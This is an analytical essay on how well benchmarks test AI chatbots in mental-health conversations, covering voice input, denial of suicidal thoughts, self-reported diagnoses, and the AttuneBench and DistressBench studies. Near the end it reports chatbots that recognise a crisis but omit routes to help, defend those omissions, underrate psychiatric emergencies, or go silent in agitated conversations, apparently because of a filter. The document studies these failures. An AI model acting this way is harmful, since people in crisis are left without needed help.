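Tom takes several seconds to answer, then speaks quietly, looking at the floor. He moves slowly and doesn't seem to have washed for days. The clinician would suspect depression and ask about his mood, sleep and appetite, then ask directly about suicidal thoughts, knowing that a plain "no" would not rule them out. The clinician would also consider a physical illness and want to see Tom again within days.

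Ruth can't sit still. Twice she turns towards an empty corner as though someone had spoken, and when the clinician asks, she says she heard nothing. The clinician would consider psychosis, drugs and delirium, ask gently whether any voice has been telling her to do things, and arrange a same-day assessment. Someone would stay with her until then.

If they type the sentence into a chatbot instead, the three messages are identical. A good chatbot would ask a follow-up question, and Maya would probably mention the baby. Tom might well type "yeah, just work", and only the clinician would have a reason to keep asking after that. Software could record how long Tom took to reply, but a four-minute gap might mean that he was in despair or that he was making tea.

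### How much does voice add?

The ideal study would test a model on a person's words alone, voice alone, and both together, then compare each result with independent information about that person. Recordings of real crises are scarce, and studies so far have only approximated this design.

The largest of these studies, *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1,494 recordings of calls to a psychological support hotline in Beijing. The recordings dated from 2015 to 2017 and each lasted between 20 minutes and two hours. The hotline had followed the callers for 12 months, and psychiatrists had confirmed that 746 went on to suicidal behaviour and 748 did not.

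Song and colleagues scored nine systems with F1, which combines the share of at-risk callers a system flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

- Five systems that used only audio scored between 67.1 and 70.8.
- Four systems that used audio and a transcript scored between 73.7 and 79.0. Song and colleagues' own system was the best. The runner-up, at 76.2, was a system that other researchers had designed to detect depression.

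These results suggest that a transcript adds something to a voice. They don't tell us what a voice adds to a transcript, because no system used text alone. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues removed parts of their own system. Without the features that represent emotion in the voice, its F1 fell from 79.0 to 75.1. Without the features that pick out distorted thinking in the transcript, such as all-or-nothing statements, it fell to 75.9. (Their discussion has these two the other way round and calls distorted thinking the more important, but their own figures favour the voice, by a small margin.)

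A smaller study from the same hotline, *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024), does compare text with audio. GPT-4, given summaries of the calls and a few examples, scored 75.0, while the best of five audio systems scored 69.4. But the test included only 46 callers, and the margins of error mostly overlap (59 to 87 for text, 53 to 82 for audio). The audio systems also used features from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, which probably carry some of the words as well as the tone.

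One of the callers, a 13-year-old girl, did not say she intended to kill herself but later attempted suicide. The operator, who had heard her voice, and the model, which had not, had both scored her 6 out of 16, below the threshold for high risk.

*CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye et al., 2026) came closer to the ideal design. It used 96 recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy from YouTube, cut into 1,802 patient turns. Ten audio language models rated the patient's distress in each turn from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed). Each model did this with the audio alone, the transcript alone, and both together.

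Adding audio to the transcript reduced the average error in eight of the ten models, and the improvement was statistically significant in four of them. Most of the gains were small. The average error of the most accurate model, Gemma-4-E4B, fell from 0.746 points to 0.720. Kimi-Audio improved the most, from 1.133 to 0.987. Audio alone was no better than text overall. It was significantly better in three models and significantly worse in three others.

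Adding audio changed the ratings by more than the average in some turns where the patient's voice and words disagreed. One patient said that she couldn't be bothered to try any more. Two of the three leading models rated her distress at 3 from the transcript, but both raised it to 4 when they also had the audio, in which she hesitated and sounded close to tears. The audio also misled the models. When a patient who had just finished a difficult exercise said "I feel proud" with obvious emotion, all three models rated her distress from the audio as higher than the reference label.

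Two features of this study limit how well its results apply to real patients. First, actors, trainees or clinicians played the patients. Second, the reference labels came mainly from another AI model that was given the audio of each clip and instructed to describe the vocal evidence, which gave models with access to the audio some advantage. Five experts rated 194 of the clips, and their consensus was within one point of the label 81% of the time, but they agreed with one another only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

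The reference label also seems questionable in one case. A patient rated her anxiety about an imagined situation at nine, a very high number, but said so steadily and with a laugh. The label was 1, and models given only the audio came closest to it. That label may fairly describe how she sounded, but a therapist would still want to know that she rated her anxiety at nine.

Together, the studies support the fairly limited claim that voice adds some information to words, most clearly when the two conflict, and that current models can use part of it. Nobody has shown that adding voice would turn a poor detector of suicide risk into a good one.

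### When people deny suicidal thoughts

Text-only systems depend on what people choose to disclose, and many people conceal suicidal thoughts. *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018) examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied having suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those patients died within two days.

*How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before, as had about 30% of those who attempted suicide.

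Written denials of suicidal thoughts may be the most relevant kind for a text product. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* followed US veterans who had filled in a common depression questionnaire, whose ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Of the suicides during the study, 71.6% were among patients whose latest answer to that question was "not at all". Some of these patients may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later, so the figure does not measure how many people lied.

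*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering 5,811 suicides and found that about 60% of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. This figure includes people who denied having such thoughts and people who never raised the subject, some of whom had not been asked. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* looked at Swedish patients who died by suicide. About a third had seen a doctor about a physical condition in their last month, and most of those had no assessment of suicide risk.

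Health records of young people who die by suicide also often contain no suicidal communication. According to *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, another Swedish study, about 90% of the children and young adults who died had been in contact with health services in the previous two years. Only about 30% had any suicidal communication in their notes, and 13% had told a professional about a plan.

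Patients have understandable reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts. In Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), Obegi describes fears of being shamed, accused of seeking attention or sent to hospital. Some denials are also true when the person makes them, because suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly.

The evidence doesn't suggest that a clinician watching these patients would have seen what they were hiding. Many of them presumably made their denials face to face. Among the 157 patients, those who denied suicidal thoughts also had much the same recorded diagnoses, symptoms, behaviour and circumstances as those who admitted them.

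Most of the 157 had notes recording a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, along with current anxiety or agitation, sleep problems, isolation, and trouble with relationships, work or money. A chatbot can't see agitation as a clinician can, but it can ask about sleep, isolation, money and past attempts, and some of the people who deny suicidal thoughts will answer those questions honestly. If a developer ends the risk check when a user denies suicidal thoughts, it will miss many of the people it was meant to find.

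A "yes" to a question about suicidal thoughts still indicates a higher risk of suicide. In the questionnaire study, patients who reported such thoughts on several days died by suicide at 1.75 times the rate of those who answered "not at all", and those who had them nearly every day at 2.85 times the rate. But in the cohort studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, only 1.7% of people who reported suicidal thoughts died by suicide, over an average of about nine years. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of emergency presentations to a general psychiatric service, and only a very weak association between those thoughts and later suicide. A model that recognises every explicit statement of suicidal thoughts would therefore find many people who need care, but it would poorly predict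 which of them will die by suicide.

### Does a text product need anything more than a text test?

A developer might object that the product reads only text, so a text-only test matches the conditions of use, and a test with voices and faces would measure abilities the product will never need.

A benchmark score is only as informative as the answer key behind it. If the key is based only on the user's words, it may miss the user's true state, and a high score would not show that a chatbot can recognize that state. Text-only tests are still a reasonable way to compare chatbots that will work only from typed words.

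Suppose 100 people type "I'm fine, just tired". Ninety are just tired, and the other ten need help. A model that labels all of them "tired" is right 90 times, and no model could do better from those words alone, but it misses everyone who needs help. If the test's answer key came from readers who saw only the transcripts, they would also label all 100 people "tired", and the model would get a perfect score.

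The remedy is to keep the model's input as text but take the correct answers from another source, such as a clinician's interview or what later happened to the person. The Beijing studies did this with their 12-month follow-up. AttuneBench offers a partial remedy by asking participants what they felt, though people can withhold things from a questionnaire as easily as from a chatbot.

This kind of test would also help a developer separate two sorts of error. Sometimes a model misses an indirect sign of danger in the text, which a better model might catch. At other times the text contains no sign at all, so a better model won't help. The developer then has to decide how the product should handle users whose risk can't be judged from their words, such as which questions it asks everyone and when it brings in a person.

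### Counselling by text

A stronger objection is that people already get real help through text. Randomised trials have found that live typed sessions with a therapist can relieve depression, and many users of crisis text lines say they feel less distressed by the end of a conversation. The evidence on crisis lines is weaker, since it comes largely from users who choose to answer a survey and usually lacks a comparison group. Text may also reach people who would never say aloud what they type, perhaps including the many young chatbot users who tell nobody they are asking for advice.

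So a counsellor can do useful work without seeing or hearing the person, and the lack of these signs is no reason to reject all text products. But the counsellors in these services are trained, know which signs they are missing, and can turn to other people for help.

The Beijing hotline is a useful comparison, although it works by telephone, because its operators can't see their callers either. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* describes what they do about it:

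1. The operator works through a suicide-risk scale with 12 factors, including suicidal thoughts and plans, hopelessness, recent stress, alcohol and past attempts. This takes 10 to 15 minutes. If the caller is in immediate danger, the operator starts helping first and fits the questions in later.
2. For a caller at imminent risk, the operator may draw up a safety plan with them or contact their family, their friends or the police.
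3. The operator arranges to call back after one day, one week, one month and three months. If the caller can't be reached, the operator asks a family member how they are.

The scale predicted poorly. In the 46-caller test, it identified 60% of the callers who went on to suicidal behaviour and wrongly flagged 59% of those who did not. But the hotline does not have to rely on that one judgement, because the operator calls the next day and has another chance to notice that something is wrong.

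A developer who cites text counselling as a precedent would need to provide equivalent safeguards. A chatbot that can detect distress and provide a crisis number reproduces the text format, but that format was probably not what made the counselling safe.

### Would a microphone or a camera solve the problem?

Many chatbots can already process audio, and some can process images or video. Adding voice input to a mental-health product would recover some of the missing information, but it would also introduce new errors.

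The best system in the Beijing study flagged about 82% of the callers who went on to suicidal behaviour and about a quarter of those who did not. Because half of the callers in that dataset were at high risk, 76% of the flags were correct. In a service where 5% of users were at high risk, the same error rates would produce about 41 correct flags and 240 false ones for every 1,000 users, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Song and colleagues intend the system to support counsellors, not to make decisions by itself, and they call for prospective testing before deployment.

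Accuracy may also vary between groups. The hotline data come from one Chinese centre, and the therapy recordings are all in English. Accents, background noise and people talking over one another can corrupt both the transcript and the reading of the voice. Only three of the ten audio models that Hu and colleagues tested had documented any emotion-recognition data in their training. The standard emotion-recognition datasets contain short clips of general speech, none from therapy.

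Faces raise similar problems. JoVE's *Mental Status Examination*, a training guide, explains that patients may make less eye contact because of cultural norms or past discrimination in healthcare, and that clinicians should note this without treating it as a symptom. A clinician can ask about a patient's background or get to know them. Software that scored eye contact from a camera could consistently give these patients lower scores.

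Recordings are also more sensitive than most typed messages, because a voice or face can identify someone even after the developer removes their name. Hu and colleagues tested only models that a clinic could run on its own machines, because sending therapy recordings to a commercial service raises questions about who keeps them. The Beijing researchers processed the calls locally and passed only anonymised summaries to GPT-4. A developer who wants to use voice has to weigh a modest gain in accuracy against these privacy risks. Users who already fear being found out may also disclose less to a product that records them.

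A product that speaks can also do harm through its voice. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) argues that the warmth and tone of synthetic speech affect how a user relates to a chatbot, and that tests based on transcripts cannot detect the harms that follow. The concern is greatest for people who rely on voice because they live alone or find typing difficult, including those in acute distress. Testing such a product requires listening to it, because a soothing reply and a brusque one can have the same transcript.

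## What can self-reported diagnoses tell us?

AttuneBench asked applicants which mental-health diagnoses they had, and five of the eleven people accepted named at least one. These diagnoses are self-reported, meaning that the participants stated them and no clinician or record confirmed them. A developer might treat these five people's results as evidence of how a model would do with patients. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often self-reported diagnoses are right and on who is able to report one.

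### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers who want to know whether someone has depression usually rely on one of these:

- **A self-reported diagnosis.** The person says whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with depression. This takes seconds, but the answer may refer to an illness that ended ten years ago.
- **A screening questionnaire.** The person rates their recent symptoms. The PHQ-9, a common one for depression, has nine items scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as positive. The total cannot distinguish depression from another illness with similar symptoms.
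- **A structured clinical interview.** A trained clinician asks set questions, follows up on the answers and rules out other explanations. Researchers treat this as the reference standard. Cheaper versions have a fixed script that a layperson can read out, which leaves no room for clinical judgement.
- **A medical record.** This contains what clinicians wrote while treating the person, so it covers only people who sought care and received a diagnosis.

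### How well do they agree?

For depression, self-reported diagnoses agree moderately with clinicians' assessments. Sanchez-Villegas, Schlatter and colleagues (2008), in *Validity of a self-reported diagnosis of depression*, followed up members of a large study of Spanish university graduates. Of 62 people who had reported a doctor's diagnosis, psychiatrists and clinical psychologists confirmed depression in 46 (74.2%). Of 42 who had reported no diagnosis, 34 (81%) did not have depression. The study used "depression" broadly. Only 42% of the confirmed cases were major depressive episodes, and 30% were adjustment disorders, which are reactions to a stressful event.

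Despite those percentages, many cases were missed, because far more graduates answered "no" than "yes". Applying the percentages to all 7,264 graduates in the study gives 694 who correctly reported depression and about 1,200 who had it without reporting a diagnosis. Only 37% of the graduates with depression therefore reported it, while 96% of those without it correctly answered "no". Fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part in the check, which Sanchez-Villegas and colleagues acknowledge may have made self-report look more accurate than it is.

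Self-reported diagnoses match symptom criteria less often for anxiety than for depression. *Indicators of mental disorders in UK Biobank* compares reported diagnoses with these criteria in 157,363 participants in a British health study. Of those who reported a depression diagnosis, 62% met the criteria for depression at some point in their lives. Of those who reported an anxiety diagnosis, only 26% met the criteria for anxiety, while 53% met those for depression. Some of the mismatch may arise because the criteria are narrower than what doctors call anxiety in practice.

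A smaller pilot, *Validation of UK Biobank data for mental health outcomes*, also used health records. Among 279 participants with a depression diagnosis from any source, 123 (44.1%) had only their own report to support it. Their reports may still have been correct, since the records may not have covered their treatment.

Medical records and interviews also disagree with each other. *Depression and violence* checked depression diagnoses in Sweden's national patient register against those made by expert teams during four-week, court-ordered assessments of 3,059 people. The two sources agreed on 88% of the patients, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most patients fell into the same category. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.32 out of a possible 1. *Resemblance of Symptoms for Major Depression* found the same average for individual symptoms in interviews and hospital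 records. Agreement was lowest for insomnia, at 0.14, even though the two sources matched closely on age of onset. Scripted interviews conducted by laypeople also disagree with clinical interviews. *Epidemiological and clinical aspects of bipolar disorders* cites a European project in which their agreement on mood disorders ranged from 0.23 in Spain to 0.49 in France.

According to *The Autism–Tics, ADHD and other Comorbidities inventory (A-TAC)*, reviewers used patients' medical records to confirm 96% of the autism diagnoses in the Swedish register. This compares one kind of record with another, so it does not show how often an adult who ticks "autism" on a form has a diagnosis. The evidence for ADHD is even weaker. *ADHD, comorbid disorders and psychosocial functioning* used Norway's patient registry to study children with ADHD, and reports that the reliability of the registry's diagnoses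 was unknown.

### What does a positive questionnaire mean?

A developer could give every participant a screening questionnaire instead of asking about past diagnoses. The number to look at then is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a positive result who really have the condition. It depends on three things:

- sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive;
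- specificity, the share of people without it who test negative;
- prevalence, the share of the whole group who have it.

In a group of any size, the proportion who have the condition and test positive is sensitivity × prevalence. The proportion who don't have it but test positive anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the first of these divided by their sum:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

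For the PHQ-9, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each at the usual cutoff of 10. The figures come from a pooled analysis by Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*. Suppose that 1,000 people fill in the questionnaire and that 10% of them have major depression:

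- Of the 100 people with depression, 85 test positive and 15 test negative.
- Of the 900 people without it, 135 test positive and 765 test negative.
- So 220 people test positive, and 85 of them have depression. The PPV is 85/220, or about 39%.

A negative result is much more informative, because 765 of the 780 people who test negative (98%) don't have depression. But counting all 220 positives as depressed would give more than twice the true number. Köse and colleagues report that this common practice can inflate estimates two- to threefold.

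The PPV falls to 23% at 5% prevalence and rises to 79% in a clinic where 40% of patients are depressed. The 10% prevalence in the example is realistic for research samples. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* describes a pooled database of 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary. In that database, the best cutoff ranged from 3 in one study to 18 in another, although many of the studies were small enough for chance to explain some of the variation. In primary care in Botswana, *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* found a sensitivity of 68.6% and a specificity of 79.6% at the usual cutoff. With those figures, the PPV at 10% prevalence would be about 27%.

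The same formula works for a self-reported diagnosis. With the Spanish estimates of 37% sensitivity and 96% specificity, its PPV at 10% prevalence is about 50%. Recruiting people by asking about past diagnoses would probably produce a group with fewer false positives than using a questionnaire, but it would miss most people with depression.

### AttuneBench's results by diagnosis

Lubrano and colleagues compared conversations from participants who reported a diagnosis with conversations from those who reported none. On emotion tracking with partial credit for near misses, the eleven models averaged 0.310 for participants without a diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. The score fell in all eleven models. The composite score went the other way:

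| Participants' self-reported diagnosis | Conversations | Average composite | Change from "none" | Models that scored higher than with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 51.9 | | |
| Any | 93 | 52.8 | +0.84 | 9 of 11 |
| Anxiety or depression | 73 | 54.0 | +2.04 | 9 of 11 |
| Autism or ADHD | 43 | 52.2 | +0.25 | 7 of 11 |

The change for participants who reported autism or ADHD was too small to distinguish from chance. Results also varied considerably by model. With participants who reported any diagnosis, GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points and Mistral Large lost 2.4.

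The composite can rise while emotion tracking falls because emotion tracking is half of a component worth 24 points out of 100, so it contributes at most 12. A fall of 0.109 (the unrounded difference) lowers the composite by 0.109 × 12, or about 1.3 points. The other measures must have gained a little over 2 points, which more than offset this. One of them was the models' accuracy at describing what a reply had done, which was 87.8% for participants with anxiety or depression and 83.7% for those with no diagnosis. A developer who looked only at the composite would think that models do slightly better with diagnosed users, even though their score for tracking those users' feelings was about a third lower.

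Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the emotion-tracking score was lower because the standard list of 20 mood words suits these participants less well. This is plausible because the list includes "jittery", "hostile" and "ashamed" but no word for feeling sad, hopeless or numb, so a depressed participant might have to tag a message with a word that only roughly fits. The lower score would then be partly due to the test rather than the models, which would also explain why every model was affected. They suggest that the composite was higher because participants with anxiety or depression gave richer emotional signals. This is hard to reconcile with the first suggestion, since richer signals should have made emotions easier to track.

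The gap may instead have more to do with how the conversations went than with diagnosis. Emotion tracking averaged 0.195 in the 40 conversations where the participant's mood worsened, compared with 0.287 where mood improved. If participants with a diagnosis had more of the conversations where mood worsened, that alone could produce some of the gap. Lubrano and colleagues don't report how diagnosis and mood change overlap, but anyone could work it out from the public data.

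In a separate run, the models also received the participant's psychological profile and pre-conversation mood ratings, but most scored no better on the composite.

### Five people against six

The gap in emotion tracking is large and appears in all eleven models, but it comes from comparing a group of five people with a group of six. Because the models all processed the same 200 transcripts, their agreement is weak evidence that the gap would appear with different people.

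Participants also contributed unequal numbers of conversations, from 2 to 50. One person must have supplied at least 41 of the 93 conversations in the diagnosed group, because the individual totals show that no five participants could reach 93 without one of the two most prolific. If that person used the mood words unusually, the result could largely reflect their usage. The statistical tests can't rule this out because they treat conversations as independent.

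The diagnostic groups also overlap. The anxiety or depression group and the autism or ADHD group add up to 116 conversations, but participants with any diagnosis contributed only 93. At least 23 conversations are therefore counted in both groups, which makes the difference between the two rows in the table hard to interpret.

Some of the diagnosis labels may also be wrong. If the Spanish confirmation rates applied here, we would expect about one of the five diagnosed participants to have no confirmable condition, and about one of the six others to have an unreported one. This is a rough estimate because the Spanish study covered only depression. Random labeling errors would usually make a real difference look smaller, so they are not a good reason to dismiss the gap. But with groups this small, moving one person to the other group could change the result in either direction.

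Researchers could easily check the self-reported diagnoses, at least partly, against the short screening questionnaires that participants filled in for depression, anxiety, ADHD and autistic traits. The published data include summaries of the participants' profiles, but Lubrano and colleagues left this comparison out of their first release.

I would treat the gap as a good reason to run a larger study, not as an estimate of how much worse models are at reading people with a diagnosis.

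### Who is missing?

A larger sample recruited in the same way would still leave out many of the people a developer should worry about most. AttuneBench's participants had said they were willing to discuss sensitive topics, and each conversation required 30 to 90 minutes of work. Someone in acute crisis is unlikely to apply, and it would be hard to justify paying them to continue if they did. Minors could not take part, although some ask chatbots for mental-health advice.

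All participants were native English speakers in the United States. Even well-studied questionnaires need checking again in other languages. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* found that the best cutoff for the Spanish PHQ-9 varied from 5 to 12 between studies. A test of emotional nuance is unlikely to carry over more easily.

Volunteers sometimes represent the general population fairly well. In the Norwegian ADHD study, self-selection affected how many children in a large research cohort had ADHD, but the differences from the general population were small. However, that cohort was meant to represent ordinary families. Selection is probably a more serious problem when the illness itself stops people from volunteering.

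This is especially true of people who lack insight, meaning they don't recognise that they are ill. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever, and someone with paranoid delusions may believe that the neighbours are the problem. Neither would report a current diagnosis or score high on a question about feeling unwell. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that such people may come to a chatbot to discuss their ideas, such as a grand business plan, rather than their mental health.

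Their study used invented cases instead of volunteers, so it could include people whom a survey would miss. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of a language model, at four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate emergency. Another model turned each case into a user's message, and 15 chatbots rated how soon the person needed help. About a quarter of the messages were written as if from someone else, such as a relative, because the person in the case was unlikely to write one.

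The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Two older models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, made 14 of the 23 errors. Both underestimated the case of an architect in a psychotic manic episode, with no insight, who was selling off his assets and announcing a delusional venture to his professional contacts. The chatbots often justified errors like this by noting that the person wasn't suicidal or violent. In less urgent cases, they mostly made the opposite mistake and recommended help sooner than necessary.

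These results are fairly reassuring about complete and candid messages, but they are limited evidence about users who don't recognize that they are ill. The messages had a median length of 564 words and were meant to contain every fact needed for the decision. Each also had to end by asking whether the person needed medical help, and how urgently. A man in a manic episode would be more likely to ask for help with his press release than to ask whether he needed medical help. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot would notice the illness in that case, or ask the questions that would reveal it.

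### An earlier warning from social media

Researchers who tried to detect mental illness from social-media posts had the same problem some years ago. They needed posts from people with a known diagnosis, and the easiest way to get them was to search for users who had publicly announced one.

In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues tested this approach for schizophrenia. They trained three models on Twitter users who seemed to have the condition, and a fourth on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. They tested all four on patients and healthy people whose posts were not used in training. The scores below give the probability that a model rates a random person with schizophrenia above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

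| Who the model learned from | Score on similar people | Score on diagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who announced a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| People whose announcement clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The three models trained on Twitter users did well on people like those in their training data but no better than guessing on patients, because people who talk publicly about schizophrenia write differently from many people who have it. For example, the first model had learned to treat words such as "mental" and "illness" as signs of schizophrenia, so it flagged a healthy person who used them casually. The third missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

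The study probably exaggerates the effect. The test group had only 20 patients and 9 healthy people. The first three models were trained on Twitter posts, whereas 99% of the posts in the patient dataset came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues found the language on the two platforms similar by one measure, but the change of platform may still have lowered the scores.

There seems to have been no direct replication with more patients, but the general concern has persisted. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) still lists the clinical validity of such models as an open question, and *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) cites a review of over 200 studies that identified selection bias as one of the two main threats to the field. The language models in today's chatbots are far more capable than the word-counting models of 2019 and may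 not make the same mistakes. But a benchmark could not show whether they do if all its "patients" are people willing to announce a diagnosis.

### The case for self-report

Unverified diagnoses can still be useful evidence. Psychiatrists diagnose depression largely from what patients tell them, and no blood test can confirm it. Doctors also miss many cases. Sanchez-Villegas and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners recognised only 40% of the cases of major depression that a psychiatrist's structured interview found.

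*The validity of the patient health Questionnaire-9 to screen for depression* gives a more extreme example, from 323 patients at diabetes clinics in Malawi. Interviews found major depression in 18% of the patients, but clinic staff had diagnosed it in none. The PHQ-9 separated patients with depression from those without it very well. A researcher who accepted only diagnoses from the medical records would have concluded that none of the patients were depressed.

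Self-report is inexpensive to collect and private, and it is the best evidence of what someone felt, such as shame after reading a chatbot's reply. AttuneBench uses it for this purpose. Its results by diagnosis are weak mainly because it also uses self-report to identify who is ill, in a sample of eleven.

A developer can combine the methods at a reasonable cost. In the example of 1,000 people, clinicians who interviewed only the 220 with a positive questionnaire would find 85 of the 100 people with depression. Interviewing a random sample of the other 780 would show roughly how many they had missed. The developer could then compare a model's results for people with and without confirmed depression, the first step in testing by user group. Questionnaires are unlikely to find people who lack insight, so researchers would have to reach them through the services that treat them, as Ernala and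 colleagues did, once they are well enough to consent.

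## Can a perceptive, kind reply still be unsafe?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she can't see the point of going on. The chatbot answers that it hears how hopeless she feels, that she has been carrying too much alone and that it is glad she told someone. Most people would call this reply perceptive and kind, but the chatbot doesn't ask whether she is in danger, suggest anything she could do tonight or mention anyone she could ring.

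A chatbot can recognise a crisis and do nothing useful about it. It can also respond well to what the user says but miss a danger the user only hints at, or agree warmly with a belief that is making the user ill. An emotional benchmark would catch some of these failures better than others.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The situations include suicide planning, the aftermath of an attempt, grief, eating disorders and psychosis.

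Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of about ten things that a good reply should do or avoid. There are 6,901 of these criteria in total, and each has a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The score for a conversation is simple:

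score = total weight of the criteria the reply meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

A simplified rubric for the woman above might look like this:

- acknowledges her pain (12);
- recognises how hopeless she feels (15);
- gives the number of a crisis line (18);
- suggests a way to get through the next hour (10).

The weights add up to 55. The chatbot's reply meets the first two criteria, so it scores 27/55, or 49%. In the longer conversations the model writes every reply, but only the last one counts. A model's overall score is its average across all the conversations, with three attempts at each.

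Three language models judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. To choose them, Rein and colleagues tried all 455 possible panels from 15 candidates on 75 conversations that three clinicians had marked independently. The winning panel's agreement with the clinicians was 0.73 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. Picking the best of 455 panels overstates agreement only slightly, since it stayed at 0.73 when Rein and colleagues repeated the selection and checked it on conversations they had left out. A second panel with no judge in common ranked the 25 models almost identically.

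This is good evidence that the judges apply a criterion much as a clinician would. There is weaker evidence that a high-scoring reply is good overall. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, against 58.2% for replies they would not send, and the clinicians barely agreed on which replies they would send.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference replies scored 98.7%, although they wrote these with the rubric in view. The scores differ greatly by type of criterion:

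| What the criteria ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognition of the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directions to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| A reminder that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

(The last row matters least. The drafting model put such a criterion in every rubric, and clinicians cut its share of the weight to about 5%.)

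The median model met 85.2% of the criteria for compassion but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation, which here means giving the person practical steps that reduce their distress. Several models scored above 85% on compassion and below 50% on de-escalation, so the gap exists within single models. The models did only slightly better when the danger was more urgent, averaging 70.0% with users who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% with users who were already acting on a plan.

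The **recognition-action gap** is how often a model misses at least one criterion for directing the person to help, such as naming a particular crisis service, after meeting every criterion for recognising the crisis. Counting repeat attempts, the models fully recognised the crisis 36,337 times and missed a help criterion in 12,824 of those cases, a gap of 35.3%. It was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

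The gap is less serious than it sounds, because a reply can miss one criterion and still offer help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the gap conversations. In 94.5% of them the model encouraged the user to contact some person or service, and in 77% it named a crisis line or an emergency service. It offered no route to human help in the remaining 5.5%, and no route adequate to the risk in 8%. These figures correspond to about 2 and 3 in every 100 recognised crises. Most of the gap therefore consists of incomplete or generic advice, but a service that handled 10,000 recognised crises would still offer no route to human help in about 200 of them.

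In 21% of the longer gap conversations, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Whether this is a failure is debatable, because a person in crisis may not scroll up, but a counsellor who repeated the same phone number in every message would soon sound mechanical.

The models' omissions seem to come from preference rather than ignorance. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own failed replies beside a reply that met the missing criterion. Of the scoring weight the models lost, 85% was on criteria where the model had not preferred the reply that met the criterion but could identify it after seeing the criterion's wording. When the missing step was a source of help, the models defended the omission in 39.4% of their explanations. Leaving it out may sometimes be reasonable, since someone who wants to talk about a bad week can take a hotline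 number as a way of ending the conversation. Style also accounted for part of the preference, because the models chose the more complete reply more often when another model, rather than a clinician, had written it. Rein and colleagues leave open whose judgement is clinically correct.

Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2, which ranked first, wrote a median of 747 words per reply, against 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length would move it to seventh. But the recognition-action gap hardly depends on length. It was 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% for the longest.

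One result concerns the product more than the model. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its conversations, apparently because of a filter somewhere between the model and the researchers, who couldn't tell whose it was. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that counts every refusal as safe would have recorded each of these silences as a success. (The next version, Fable 5.1, was silent in 1.7%.)

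An emotional benchmark would probably not have caught the gap itself, because neither EQ-Bench nor AttuneBench's headline score depends on what the model would say to the person.

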